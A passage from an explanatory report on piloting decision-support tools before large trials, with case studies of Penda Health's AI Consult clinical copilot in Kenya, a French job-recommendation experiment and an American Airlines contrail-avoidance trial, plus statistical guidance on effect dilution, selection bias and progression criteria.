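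In version 1, launched in February 2024, the clinician had to press a button during the visit, choose what to get feedback on, and read the model's comments. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, and that the rate rose from 4% to 47% over that period. The 60% figure may come from a later period.

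Korom told TIME that clinicians did not always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need the help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the published version of the usage study, also found that some skipped the tool because they felt confident about the case. Better advice would not help clinicians who are confident but wrong, because they never ask for it.

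*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians had asked for the model's advice, but in 62% of the visits they left their notes unchanged after receiving it. The panel judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some may have matched what the clinician had already planned, but there is little sign that clinicians were filtering out the bad advice.

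Penda's own earlier audit had found no harmful advice in 99 visits. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance that 99 visits contained none would have been about 3 in 10,000. The two reviews must therefore have differed in their standards or in the cases they covered. This matters because a redesign meant to make people follow advice more often may also make them follow harmful advice more often. Someone outside the team should check the quality of the advice before the redesign.

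### AI Consult: a traffic light in the background

In version 2, from January 2025, the model checks the record automatically at several points in every visit, instead of only on request. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means the model found no problem. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original decision.

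Penda reached this design by fixing a series of faults. It found most of them in testing before launch and the last two in the first month of live use.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| The model ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan | Run it when the clinician moves on from a field in the record |
| Acknowledging a red alert started another check, often of a half-written note, which led to more red alerts | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
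| Red alerts appeared for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically fill every time | A more lenient threshold |
| The tool had only red pop-ups, which were too disruptive for moderate problems | The yellow bell |
| Nothing appeared when all was well, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | The green tick |
| Alerts asked for things the clinics did not routinely do, such as measuring children's blood pressure | New instructions to the model |
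| Replies became slow when many clinicians used the tool at once | Faster code, with an average reply time under three seconds |

The first fault shows that correct advice can come too late. A clinician who has just told a patient to collect an antibiotic finds it awkward to reverse that instruction. The missing tick caused a similar problem, because without it clinicians could not tell whether the model had found nothing or was still running.

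Penda set the thresholds mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples. The examples made missing vital signs a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Rewording an instruction has less predictable effects than changing a number, and an edit meant to reduce one kind of alert may affect others. A team that works this way should rerun the same set of past visits after every edit and check which alerts change colour.

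Penda's staff discovered the slow replies only in live use, while watching clinicians at every clinic. They traced the delays partly to the number of simultaneous requests, which earlier tests had not reproduced. Penda also preferred a fast model, GPT-4o, to the slower "reasoning" models, because better advice would be of little use if it arrived after the clinician had decided.

Korom and colleagues do not describe any randomised comparison of the versions before and after each change. The faults were real and most of the repairs look sensible, but without such a comparison nobody can tell how much each repair contributed.

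### The "left in red" rate

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the rest, the system ran silently and logged the colours it would have shown.

Penda used the "left in red" rate to track how clinicians responded. When a clinician edits the record after a red alert, the model checks it again. A visit counts as left in red if the last check in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, is still red, so the rate should fall as clinicians deal with more of the alerts.

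Penda needed the silent group to interpret this figure, because some warnings disappear without anyone seeing them. For example, a clinician who enters the vital signs late clears the warning that they are missing. In the silent group, 45–50% of visits started red and about 40% ended red. Without this comparison, Penda might have credited its alerts with this drop.

The rate began at 35–40% in both groups, and in the first month clinicians with the tool did only slightly better than those without it. Penda's reviewers judged most of the red alerts sound, so poor advice did not seem to be the main problem. But Penda could not tell from the rate whether clinicians had missed the alerts, closed them unread or rejected them.

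Some clinicians probably never saw the red alerts, which did not appear reliably at first. The system also did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. During this period, an infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. A live pilot should record what appears on the screen from the first day, for safety as much as for the analysis.

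In March, Penda began to promote the tool actively. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Each clinician with the tool also received their left-in-red rate and their decile among their peers. Some had been writing their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so the coaches asked them to write during the visit. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

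The share of visits that started red also fell in the group with the tool, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned what would trigger a red alert. In the silent group, roughly 84% of the visits that started red also ended red, assuming that nearly all visits that ended red had started that way. At that rate, about 29% of visits with the tool would have ended red. So about half of the 20-point gap between the groups in visits that ended red came from fewer red alerts at the start, and the other half from clinicians responding to the alerts they received.

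Not all clinicians improved. The rate fell from about 20% to zero among those who had responded best to the alerts, but rose again towards the end among those who had responded least. Korom and colleagues suspect that the latter group had lost interest in the tool.

### When the AI grades its own influence

The left-in-red rate measures whether the final record satisfies the model. If the model is wrong, the rate improves when clinicians give in and worsens when they stand firm. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient could not keep any medicine down.

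Korom and colleagues compared the colours with independent physicians' ratings of the notes. The physicians did not know which group a visit belonged to. The table shows how often they found an error, grouped by the last colour in the relevant category.

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

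Red visits contained more errors for diagnosis and treatment, but the colour was unrelated to the physicians' judgement for the choice of tests. A team that tried to reduce red alerts for the choice of tests would therefore have had no reason to expect better care.

Even a colour that tracks quality can become less informative when people try to change it. A clinician can clear some alerts by adding a sentence to the notes without treating the patient any differently, and ranking clinicians by the rate gives them a reason to do so. Penda could have kept the rate as a quick signal for the design team and had physicians review a small sample of visits each week to check it.

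### What the 2025 rollout found

The study covered 39,849 visits up to 18 April 2025. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 39,579, with 20,589 visits in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 for that group, which produces the published total, so one of the counts probably has two digits swapped.) A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The ratings imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49. Adjusting for differences between clinicians barely changed these results.

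The effects had been smaller in the first month, except on the choice of tests:

| Reduction in errors | First month | From March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that the coaching worked, and OpenAI calls Penda's efforts "strikingly effective". The coaching may well have helped, but by March the tool was also faster and more reliable, its thresholds had changed, and clinicians had had a month of practice. Every clinician with the tool experienced all of this, so the study cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the interface. The improvement itself is also uncertain, because the published intervals suggest that the differences between the two periods could be due to chance for both diagnosis (p ≈ 0.18) and treatment (p ≈ 0.07). The fall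 in the left-in-red rate is much clearer evidence that behaviour changed.

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a university group, warns that unusually high error rates at the start and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also agreed with one another only modestly, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

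A more serious concern is that the physicians judged written notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. Notes in the group with the tool were about 100 characters longer, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. Language models rated the same notes more favorably than the physicians did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written to pass one language model's checks may also score well with another.

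Contamination could instead have made the study understate the benefit, if colleagues without the tool also improved their care. Notes in the silent group grew from about 400 to 490 characters, and one clinician mentioned a "ripple effect" on those colleagues.

Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Penda reached only about 39% of patients, and few of them were still unwell. Some of the other measures may improve when care is poor. Of the patients whom the physicians thought had received an inappropriate medicine, 8% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the patients given an inappropriate medicine had got the one they wanted.

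The clinicians were much more positive. All who answered a survey said that AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% said it did so substantially. But only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool responded, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes).

### Using one experiment to design the next

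Penda revised its tool mainly through observation and feedback, while a French project used two randomised experiments. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026, *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*) worked with France's public employment service to improve a system that recommends vacancies to job seekers. They changed the recommendation algorithm, so their versions are not strictly design variants, but their method of revising between rounds would work equally well for a display.

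Bied and colleagues started with two algorithms. One ranked vacancies by how well they matched the job seeker's stated preferences, and the other by the predicted chance of being hired. The rankings were very different. On average, the vacancy that the hiring algorithm ranked first came 2,027th in the preference ranking. They argued that a good recommendation needs both qualities, since a job that someone wants is of little use to them if they have no chance of getting it.

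The first experiment, in March 2022, tested this idea on 18,947 job seekers. Each saw ten vacancies from one of five algorithms: the two originals and three mixtures of them. The even mixture did best on ratings and clicks. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies from the preference algorithm and about 4.8% of those from the even mixture. The experiment produced only three hires, far too few to compare the algorithms on hiring.

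Bied and colleagues took the winning mixture's success as evidence that the hiring algorithm lacked information about what people wanted. They built that information into a new version of the algorithm rather than simply adopting the mixture. They also trained another algorithm to predict which vacancies people would apply for, and fed its predictions into the new hiring algorithm.

In June 2023, the researchers tested six algorithms on 30,973 job seekers. The new hiring algorithm and the application algorithm each led to about twice the application rate of the old preference algorithm. An even mixture of the new hiring algorithm and the preference algorithm, built like the winner of the first round, increased applications by less. The reason for the first round's result carried over more than the exact mixture did.

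In the second experiment, the researchers again included both original algorithms, retrained on newer data. In the first round, the old hiring algorithm had drawn about 16% more applications than the preference algorithm, a difference that was significant only at the 10% level. In the second round, it drew no more applications than the preference algorithm. If the researchers had compared the new algorithms only with figures from 2022, they would have missed this change and could not have ruled out changes in the job market as the cause of the new algorithms' success.

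They also added an algorithm that predicted hires, as the old one did, but with a different machine-learning method. It also drew more applications than the originals, so the method seems to matter as well as the goal. The experiment could not have shown this if every new algorithm had changed both.

### Testing several changes at once

The first French experiment also varied the display. Some job seekers saw star ratings beside the first two vacancies, showing how well each job matched their preferences and how likely they were to be hired. The experiment used a factorial design, in which researchers test every combination of two or more features, so five algorithms and two displays gave ten groups. Each person contributed to the comparisons of both algorithms and displays, so testing the display required no extra participants.

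Penda could have used a factorial design to separate its coaching from its interface. Suppose it had randomly assigned some clinics to coaching and others to none, and given half of each the improved interface. Invented left-in-red rates might look like this:

| | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 38% | 32% |
| Improved interface | 34% | 20% |

The improved interface lowers the rate by 8 points on average, and the coaching lowers it by 10. The interface lowers the rate by 4 points without coaching and by 12 points with coaching. This 8-point difference is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the other. For example, coaching clinicians to act on alerts may achieve little if the alerts still arrive too late.

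With groups of equal size, estimating an interaction between features as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many cases. A small factorial pilot can therefore show which features help on average, but can detect only large interactions. Penda would also have had few clinics to compare. A clinic testing a pop-up that has five features with two options each would have 32 combinations to build and check, and some may make no sense on a real screen.

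Another way to save cases is adaptive allocation, in which the share of cases assigned to each design changes as results come in. The clinic might begin with equal shares for four pop-ups, then each week assign more patients to the versions that have led to more correct decisions, so that fewer patients are assigned to a poor design. The method works best when results arrive quickly, so it would suit a measure such as tests ordered within seven days better than complications years later.

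Adaptive allocation also makes the results harder to interpret. If one version gets most of its patients in October and another in December, a flu outbreak could explain the difference in their results. A version that starts badly by chance receives fewer patients, which leaves less data to correct its estimate. The clinic should keep a fixed share of patients on the current design and compare versions within the same week. It should also allocate patients based on how often each version leads to correct decisions, not on its take rate.

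### Why the best design looks better than it is

When a clinic picks the design with the best result, that result tends to overstate the design's effect, even if the experiment is sound. Suppose the clinic tests five pop-ups, and each truly raises the share of correct decisions by 3 percentage points. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, and the errors are independent. If the clinic repeated the pilot many times and ranked the five estimates each time, the average at each rank, from lowest to highest, would be about −1.7, 1.0, 3.0, 5.0 and 7.7 points.

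The clinic would naturally choose the version with the highest estimate and report a gain of about 7.7 points. This follows from a standard result that the largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

expected best estimate = 3 + 1.16 × 4 ≈ 7.7.

The chosen pop-up is no worse than the others, so the choice itself does no harm. The damage comes when the clinic uses the estimate to plan its trial. The number of cases a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. A trial planned for 7.7 points would be too small by a factor of

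(7.7 ÷ 3)² ≈ 6.5.

A trial that small would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the true effect, although the clinic believed the chance was 80%. The trial would probably end without a clear result, and the clinic might abandon a useful design.

The exaggeration grows with the number of designs. With ten pop-ups, the best would appear to raise correct decisions by about 9.2 points. The exaggeration is smaller if all the designs share one comparison group, because their errors are not independent. With five pop-ups and a shared comparison group the same size as each pop-up's group, the best would appear to raise correct decisions by about 6.3 points.

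Repeated rounds increase the overestimate. If the clinic chose a wording, then a position and then a colour in three such rounds, it would expect a combined gain of about 23 points. Assuming the effects add up, the true gain would be 9.

The simplest remedy is to test the winning design again on new cases and use only the new result as the estimate. In the example, that estimate would average 3 points. It would still be uncertain, but it would no longer be inflated by having picked the design with the best score.

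If the clinic can't run another round, it can split its data at random, choose the design on one half and estimate the effect on the other. Bied and colleagues did something similar when they compared their algorithms. They built their measure of a good recommendation from half of the job seekers and used it to score the algorithms on the other half. They repeated the analysis over many random splits so that the result would not depend on any one of them. But the standard error in each half of the clinic's data would rise from 4 to 5.7 points, and the clinic would be more likely to pick a worse design.

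Shrinkage uses all the data, by pulling each estimate towards the average:

adjusted estimate = average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)] × (estimate − average).

Here SE is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across designs. If τ is 2 points, the winner's estimate falls from 7.7 to 3.9. If the true effects do not differ, τ is 0 and the winner's estimate becomes the average, 3. Five designs are too few to measure τ well, so the clinic should try several plausible values. It also has to average over every design it tested, even those it dropped early.

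Whichever method it uses, the clinic should base the size of the trial on the smallest worthwhile improvement and use the pilot's estimate only to decide whether to run the trial.

### Freezing the version

Before the trial, the clinic should record everything that could affect how doctors respond: the wording, the threshold, the rule for when the pop-up appears, and the exact version of the model. For a language model, it should also record the full instructions. A supplier's update can change the advice even if the screen looks the same.

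The last repair can introduce a new fault, as Penda's experience with acknowledged alerts suggests, so the clinic should briefly check the frozen version in live use. If there is a problem, the clinic should fix it and repeat the check. During the trial, the clinic should make only changes needed for safety and record the date of each.

Training and coaching belong in this description too. The 2025 results for AI Consult came from clinicians who had received personal feedback and a ranking. By contrast, the randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) added no incentives to promote the tool's use, and it found no significant difference in treatment failure.

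## From pilot result to large trial

A pilot measures changes in decisions, while the trial that follows usually measures outcomes. Most changed decisions don't change the outcome, so a design that has a large effect on decisions in the pilot may have too small an effect on outcomes for the trial to detect.

### The dilution formula

Suppose a tool can affect an outcome only by changing a decision, and never pushes anyone away from the suggested decision. Cases in which people would have decided the same way without the tool then add nothing to its effect, and the average over all eligible cases is

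effect on the outcome = added take rate × effect per changed decision.

The added take rate is the share of cases in which people make the suggested decision when the tool is on, minus that share when it is off. With the figures assumed earlier for the invented clinic, the pop-up adds 25 tests per 100 flagged patients, and each extra test prevents 0.04 complications. The pop-up therefore prevents 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 complications per flagged patient, or one per 100 flagged patients.

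The formula can mislead if the tool also makes some decisions worse. Suppose the pop-up prompts 30 extra tests per 100 flagged patients but leads doctors to skip 5 they would have ordered. The net change is still 25. If each skipped test would have prevented 0.1 complications, because the doctors' own suspicions were well founded, the benefit falls to 30 × 0.04 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 complications prevented per 100 flagged patients.

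If the pop-up raises the take rate by half as much, the effect is halved and the trial needs roughly four times as many patients. For example, if doctors ordered 12.5 extra tests per 100 flagged patients instead of 25, complications would fall from 4% to 3.5% instead of 3%, and the trial would need about 22,600 patients in each group instead of 5,300. Enrolling patients whom the tool can't help also dilutes the effect. The model flags one patient in 20, so in a trial of all the clinic's patients the pop-up would add only 1.25 tests per 100.

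### The American Airlines contrail trial

Aircraft that fly through cold, humid air can leave contrails, lines of ice cloud that trap heat. A small change of altitude or route often avoids them. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether airline dispatchers, who plan flights and share control of them with the pilots, would make such changes in their normal work. The trial covered American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to the treatment or control group.

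A flight entered the trial only if a machine-learning model predicted that its contrails would cause warming equivalent to more than 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For flights in the treatment group, the planning software showed a coloured border and offered a contrail-avoiding plan alongside one or more ordinary plans. Dispatchers could release whichever plan they liked, and taking part was voluntary. The software displayed control flights as usual. After the trial, an automated system matched each flight with contrails in satellite images.

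| Flights | Number | Contrail per flight | Reduction against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,172 | 255 km | – |
| All treatment flights | 1,232 | 228 km | 11.6% |
| Avoidance plan released | 190 | 170 km | 29.5% |
| Released and flown as planned | 112 | 95 km | 62.0% |

The third column is the published totals divided by the number of flights. The last column uses contrail per kilometre flown and adjusts for aircraft type.

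The 11.6% is an intention-to-treat result, which counts every flight assigned to the treatment group, whatever the dispatcher did. The 62% is a per-protocol result, which counts only flights that used the avoidance plan as intended.

Dispatchers released the avoidance plan for 15.4% of treatment flights. Sankar and colleagues report that 7.8% of treatment flights also flew it as planned, but 112 out of 1,232 flights is 9.1%. The 7.8% figure, which would be about 96 flights, fits their remark that crews deviated from about half of the released plans. The count of 112 implies that crews deviated from 41%.

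### Why the parts do not add up

If only the flights that followed an avoidance plan made fewer contrails, the formula gives an overall reduction of 7.8% × 62% ≈ 4.8%, or 5.6% using the count of 112. Both are less than half of the 11.6% reduction measured in the trial.

The published totals show where the rest lies. If treatment flights had averaged as much contrail as control flights, they would have made about 33,400 km more than they did. The 112 flights that followed the plan account for 18,000 km of this. Another 17,100 km comes from the 1,042 flights for which dispatchers released an ordinary plan, which averaged 239 km of contrail. (The 78 flights whose crews had an avoidance plan but did not follow it averaged 277 km, which offsets a little of the reduction.)

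Chance alone may explain the gap. The 95% interval for the intention-to-treat result runs from 2.1% to 20.3%, so a true reduction of 5% is quite possible. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers assigned city pairs for weeks at a time but calculated the interval as if they had assigned each flight separately. One spell of humid air over the Atlantic can affect every flight on a route.

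Assigning so few units also left the groups unequal. New York–London was in the control group from the fifth week to the end. Boeing 777s made up 74% of control flights and 50% of treatment flights. Adjusting for aircraft type left the overall reduction at 11.6%, so aircraft type does not seem to explain the reduction, but the adjustment cannot remove differences in routes or weather. After the same adjustment, treatment flights burned 0.55% less fuel than control flights, although avoiding contrails should burn slightly more. Sankar and colleagues attribute this to remaining differences between the groups, which could have affected contrails too.

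Selection makes the gap harder to explain. Dispatchers reported that they released fewer avoidance plans when they were busy, and the storms that keep them busy may also come with more contrails. The flights that followed an avoidance plan might therefore have made fewer contrails anyway, which would make the 62% too high. To check, the researchers compared each of these flights' forecast contrails with the forecast for an ordinary plan for the same flight, and found a reduction of 49%. With that figure, the formula gives only 4.5%. Selection cannot change the total for the whole treatment group, because it affects only how the flights are divided into subgroups.

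The border or the contrail map may also have led dispatchers to alter ordinary plans. Dispatchers often edit plans by hand, and a flight they rerouted around humid air would still count as one without an avoidance plan. The formula would then fail, because the tool would have affected flights through decisions that nobody counted. Sankar and colleagues did compare these flights' actual paths with their ordinary plans, but they did so to choose the best-matching type of plan as a baseline, so the comparison cannot rule this out. Logging every edit would have shown whether it happened.

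The trial gives good evidence that avoidance plans reduce visible contrails when crews fly them. It gives weaker evidence that offering the plans on this screen cuts contrails by 12%, and anyone planning a similar trial would be safer assuming about 5%.

### What the dispatchers could see

The dispatchers' screen showed contrail regions only from above. Avoidance often means climbing or descending, so dispatchers found it hard to see why a plan changed altitude. In two or three cases, they edited an avoidance plan so that it went through the contrail region, and the flight still counted as flown as planned. The software's features for following the standard tracks across the North Atlantic did not work with avoidance plans, so many dispatchers didn't attempt avoidance near the tracks. Pilots received a remark that the plan accounted for contrails, but no map of them.

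Sankar and colleagues learned about many of these problems from interviews after the trial. Their preparation had included a week on one route and simulated plans for 95 flights, which they used to choose the 10-tonne threshold. A replay in which a few dispatchers planned past flights might have exposed the missing side view earlier.

If such repairs led crews to fly avoidance plans on 40% of flights, and each plan removed 49% of the flight's contrail, the formula suggests the total would fall by about 20%. Improving the forecast so that each plan removed 70%, with crews flying plans on 9.1% of flights, would reduce the total by only 6.4%. The 20% is optimistic because avoidance might be hardest on the additional flights.

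### Operation Blue Skies

In the next large test, air traffic controllers will make the choice instead of dispatchers. Operation Blue Skies was due to begin over the eastern half of the North Atlantic in the winter of 2026/27, with a second round the following winter. Controllers will tell some flights to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet, according to Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026). In Google's announcement, *Operation Blue Skies* (2026), Hodgson and Langermann expect about 10,000 flights a year to pass through the area during test hours. Hodgson told the Associated Press that moving 1% to 5% of flights would be enough to show a significant reduction.

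The plan relies on a few flights causing most of the contrail warming. If every flight made the same amount of contrail, moving 5% of them could cut the total by at most 5%. Imperial College London's *World's first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation's climate impact* cites 2020 research in which changing the altitude of fewer than 2% of flights could reduce contrail warming by 59%. When cases contribute this unequally, the first term in the formula should be the changed cases' share of the total outcome, not their share of all cases. Forecasts also have to identify the right flights in time. Sebastian Eastham, one of the Imperial researchers evaluating the trial, calls the accuracy of these forecasts a big question.

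The dispatchers' take rate is a poor guide to what controllers will do, because controllers must also keep aircraft apart. Moving many aircraft at once may create conflicts that don't arise when an airline plans one flight at a time. *Operation Blue Skies: Contrail Avoidance at Airspace Scale*, a post from the research group Contrails.org, describes the impact of avoidance across many aircraft as largely unexplored. The organisers plan 20 to 40 test days each winter. Flights on the same day share weather, so the number of days may limit the trial's precision more than the number of flights.

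### The 2026 trial of AI Consult

AI Consult, Penda Health's traffic-light tool, had reduced errors in the 2025 rollout. Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether it improved patients' health. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

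Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The two results probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics with more failures had more patients in the tool group, the raw comparison would hide a benefit.

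Kim's (2026) NPR story, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds of treatment failure, not in the observed share of patients whose treatment failed. Dividing the clinicians evenly within each clinic, as Penda had done in the rollout, would have made the result depend less on the statistical model.

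Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were clearly higher (1.74 times), as were the odds of an appropriate treatment plan (1.71 times). As in the rollout, these ratings may partly reflect fuller notes. There was no clear difference in measures of specific decisions, namely correct use of antibiotics, incorrect malaria prescriptions, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition. However, some of these comparisons were small, and the one on antibiotics included only 315 patients.

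The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the clinician must have followed some or all of the advice.

### Why the trial was too small

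The planners chose a sample that could detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which the dilution formula shows was optimistic. By the end of the rollout, about 35% of visits with the tool started with a red alert. If the same was true in the trial, clinicians fully followed a red alert in about 7% of visits. To halve failures through these visits alone, the alerts would have had to prevent a failure in about one of every seven, although only one visit in 50 ends in failure. Including partly followed alerts raises the share to 27% of visits, but the alerts would still have had to prevent nearly four failures per 100 of these visits. Yellow alerts and what clinicians learned from the tool could add to the effect, but probably not enough to halve failures.

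Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected. Yet the control group's rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned, so the larger problem was the effect size they had assumed. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), co-author Alastair Denniston explains that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Better reasoning by clinicians therefore changes few outcomes.

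A fall from 2.0% to 1.7% would be more plausible, since it is a relative reduction of 15%, close to the reduction in diagnostic and treatment errors in the rollout. The number of patients needed in each arm, before allowing for clustering, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.017 × 0.983) ÷ 0.003² ≈ 31,600.

This is about 14 times as many as for a fall to 1%. The planners had multiplied their sample by 1.5 to allow for similarities among patients of the same clinician, and expected to lose track of 10% of patients. With the same allowances, the whole trial would need about 105,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Kim that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

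Penda could not have reached this power just by running the trial longer. With about 90 patients per clinician, a multiplier of 1.5 implies a correlation of roughly 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. At that correlation, each arm needs at least 178 clinicians, no matter how many patients each one sees. Penda had little more than 100 clinicians in total. The trial's organisers considered extending it but decided against it.

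### Clinicians who had already used the tool

The rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients four days later in largely the same clinics. About half of Penda's clinicians had just used the tool for up to 11 weeks, and many had used its first version since 2024. Some clinicians in the trial's control group had therefore probably lost access to the tool only days before the trial began. Neither Korom and colleagues nor Agweyu and colleagues report how many people took part in both studies.

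This could have reduced the measured effect. During the rollout, clinicians learned to avoid red alerts, and those who moved to the control group may have kept these habits. They may instead have come to rely on the tool and done worse without it, in which case the trial would have overstated the benefit.

Earlier exposure to the tool is unlikely to have hidden a very large effect. If half of the control clinicians had used the tool in the rollout and kept half of its benefit, the trial would still have measured 75% of the full effect. It would have needed about 1.8 times as many patients to detect this smaller effect with the same power.

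Penda's records could help settle the question. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to their group in the rollout, roughly a quarter would have had the tool in both periods, a quarter in neither, and the rest in only one. A stepped double wedge creates these histories deliberately. With about 25 clinicians with each history, researchers could not compare treatment failures, but they might detect differences in how many visits would have started with a red alert.

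The rollout's results also came too late to inform the trial's plan, because PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) presented the protocol in March, before the rollout had finished. With those results, the planners might have seen that fewer errors may not lead to better recovery, since errors fell by about 15% but patients reported no clear difference in recovery.

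### Going ahead, revising or stopping

Progression criteria are rules, written before a pilot starts, for deciding whether to continue to a large trial. Under a 2016 extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline, researchers who run pilot trials should report any such rules. A single pass mark can be too crude, because a design that just misses it may need only a small repair. Many teams therefore set one range of results for going ahead, another for revising the design and a third for stopping.

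The dilution formula can supply the main threshold. Suppose the clinic's network can enrol 10,000 flagged patients in each group. Ignoring clustering, a trial of that size can reliably detect a fall in complications from 4% to about 3.26%. If each extra test prevents 0.04 complications, the pop-up must add 0.0074 ÷ 0.04 = 0.185, or 18.5 tests per 100 flagged patients. The clinic might round this up to 20 and use rules like these:

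| Measure in the pilot | Go ahead | Revise and test again | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests per 100 flagged patients | 20 or more | 8 to 19 | Fewer than 8 |
| Tests lost per 100 unflagged patients | Fewer than 1 | 1 to 3 | More than 3 |
| Alerts that appear before the doctor places orders | At least 90% | 70–89% | Below 70% after a repair |
| Patients whose later health the clinic can trace | At least 90% | 75–89% | Below 75% |

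The worst result should decide, so a large rise in tests among flagged patients cannot make up for harm to the others.

The clinic should also calculate how often its rules would lead to the wrong decision. With 200 flagged patients in each group and independent decisions, a pop-up that truly adds 25 tests per 100 would reach the threshold of 20 about 90% of the time, and one that adds 15 would reach it about 9% of the time. A pop-up that adds exactly 20 would reach it about half the time, which is a good reason to set a range below the threshold in which the clinic revises the pop-up.

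Rules like these might have sent the contrail screen back for redesign, to add a side view and improve its links to the Atlantic tracks. AI Consult is a harder case. Behaviour changed during the rollout after coaching began, but a trial measuring treatment failure would still have needed more than 100,000 patients. The sensible response would have been to keep the tool's design and change the trial, for example by studying patients with a 10% risk of treatment failure. Detecting a 15% relative reduction in that group would take about 5,800 patients per arm before allowing for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues consider the choice of main outcome for such a general tool an open question.

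### Why a pilot's effect size is a poor basis for a trial

Even a pilot of a single design gives an imprecise estimate of its effect. If the clinic tests 40 flagged patients in each group and doctors order tests for 35% of one group and 10% of the other, the 95% interval for the added take rate runs from about 7.5 to 42.5 points. The trial of complications would need about 1,650 patients per group if the true value is at the top of that range, and about 64,500 if it is at the bottom. A calculation that uses only the middle value, 25 points, doesn't show this uncertainty.

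Teams are also more likely to run a trial after an encouraging pilot. Suppose the pop-up truly adds 15 tests per 100 flagged patients, and the clinic runs a trial only if a pilot of this size finds a statistically significant increase. The pilots that lead to a trial would show an average gain of about 22 tests per 100, and a trial based on that figure would have less than half the patients it needed. Choosing the best of several designs, as in the previous section, inflates the estimate further.

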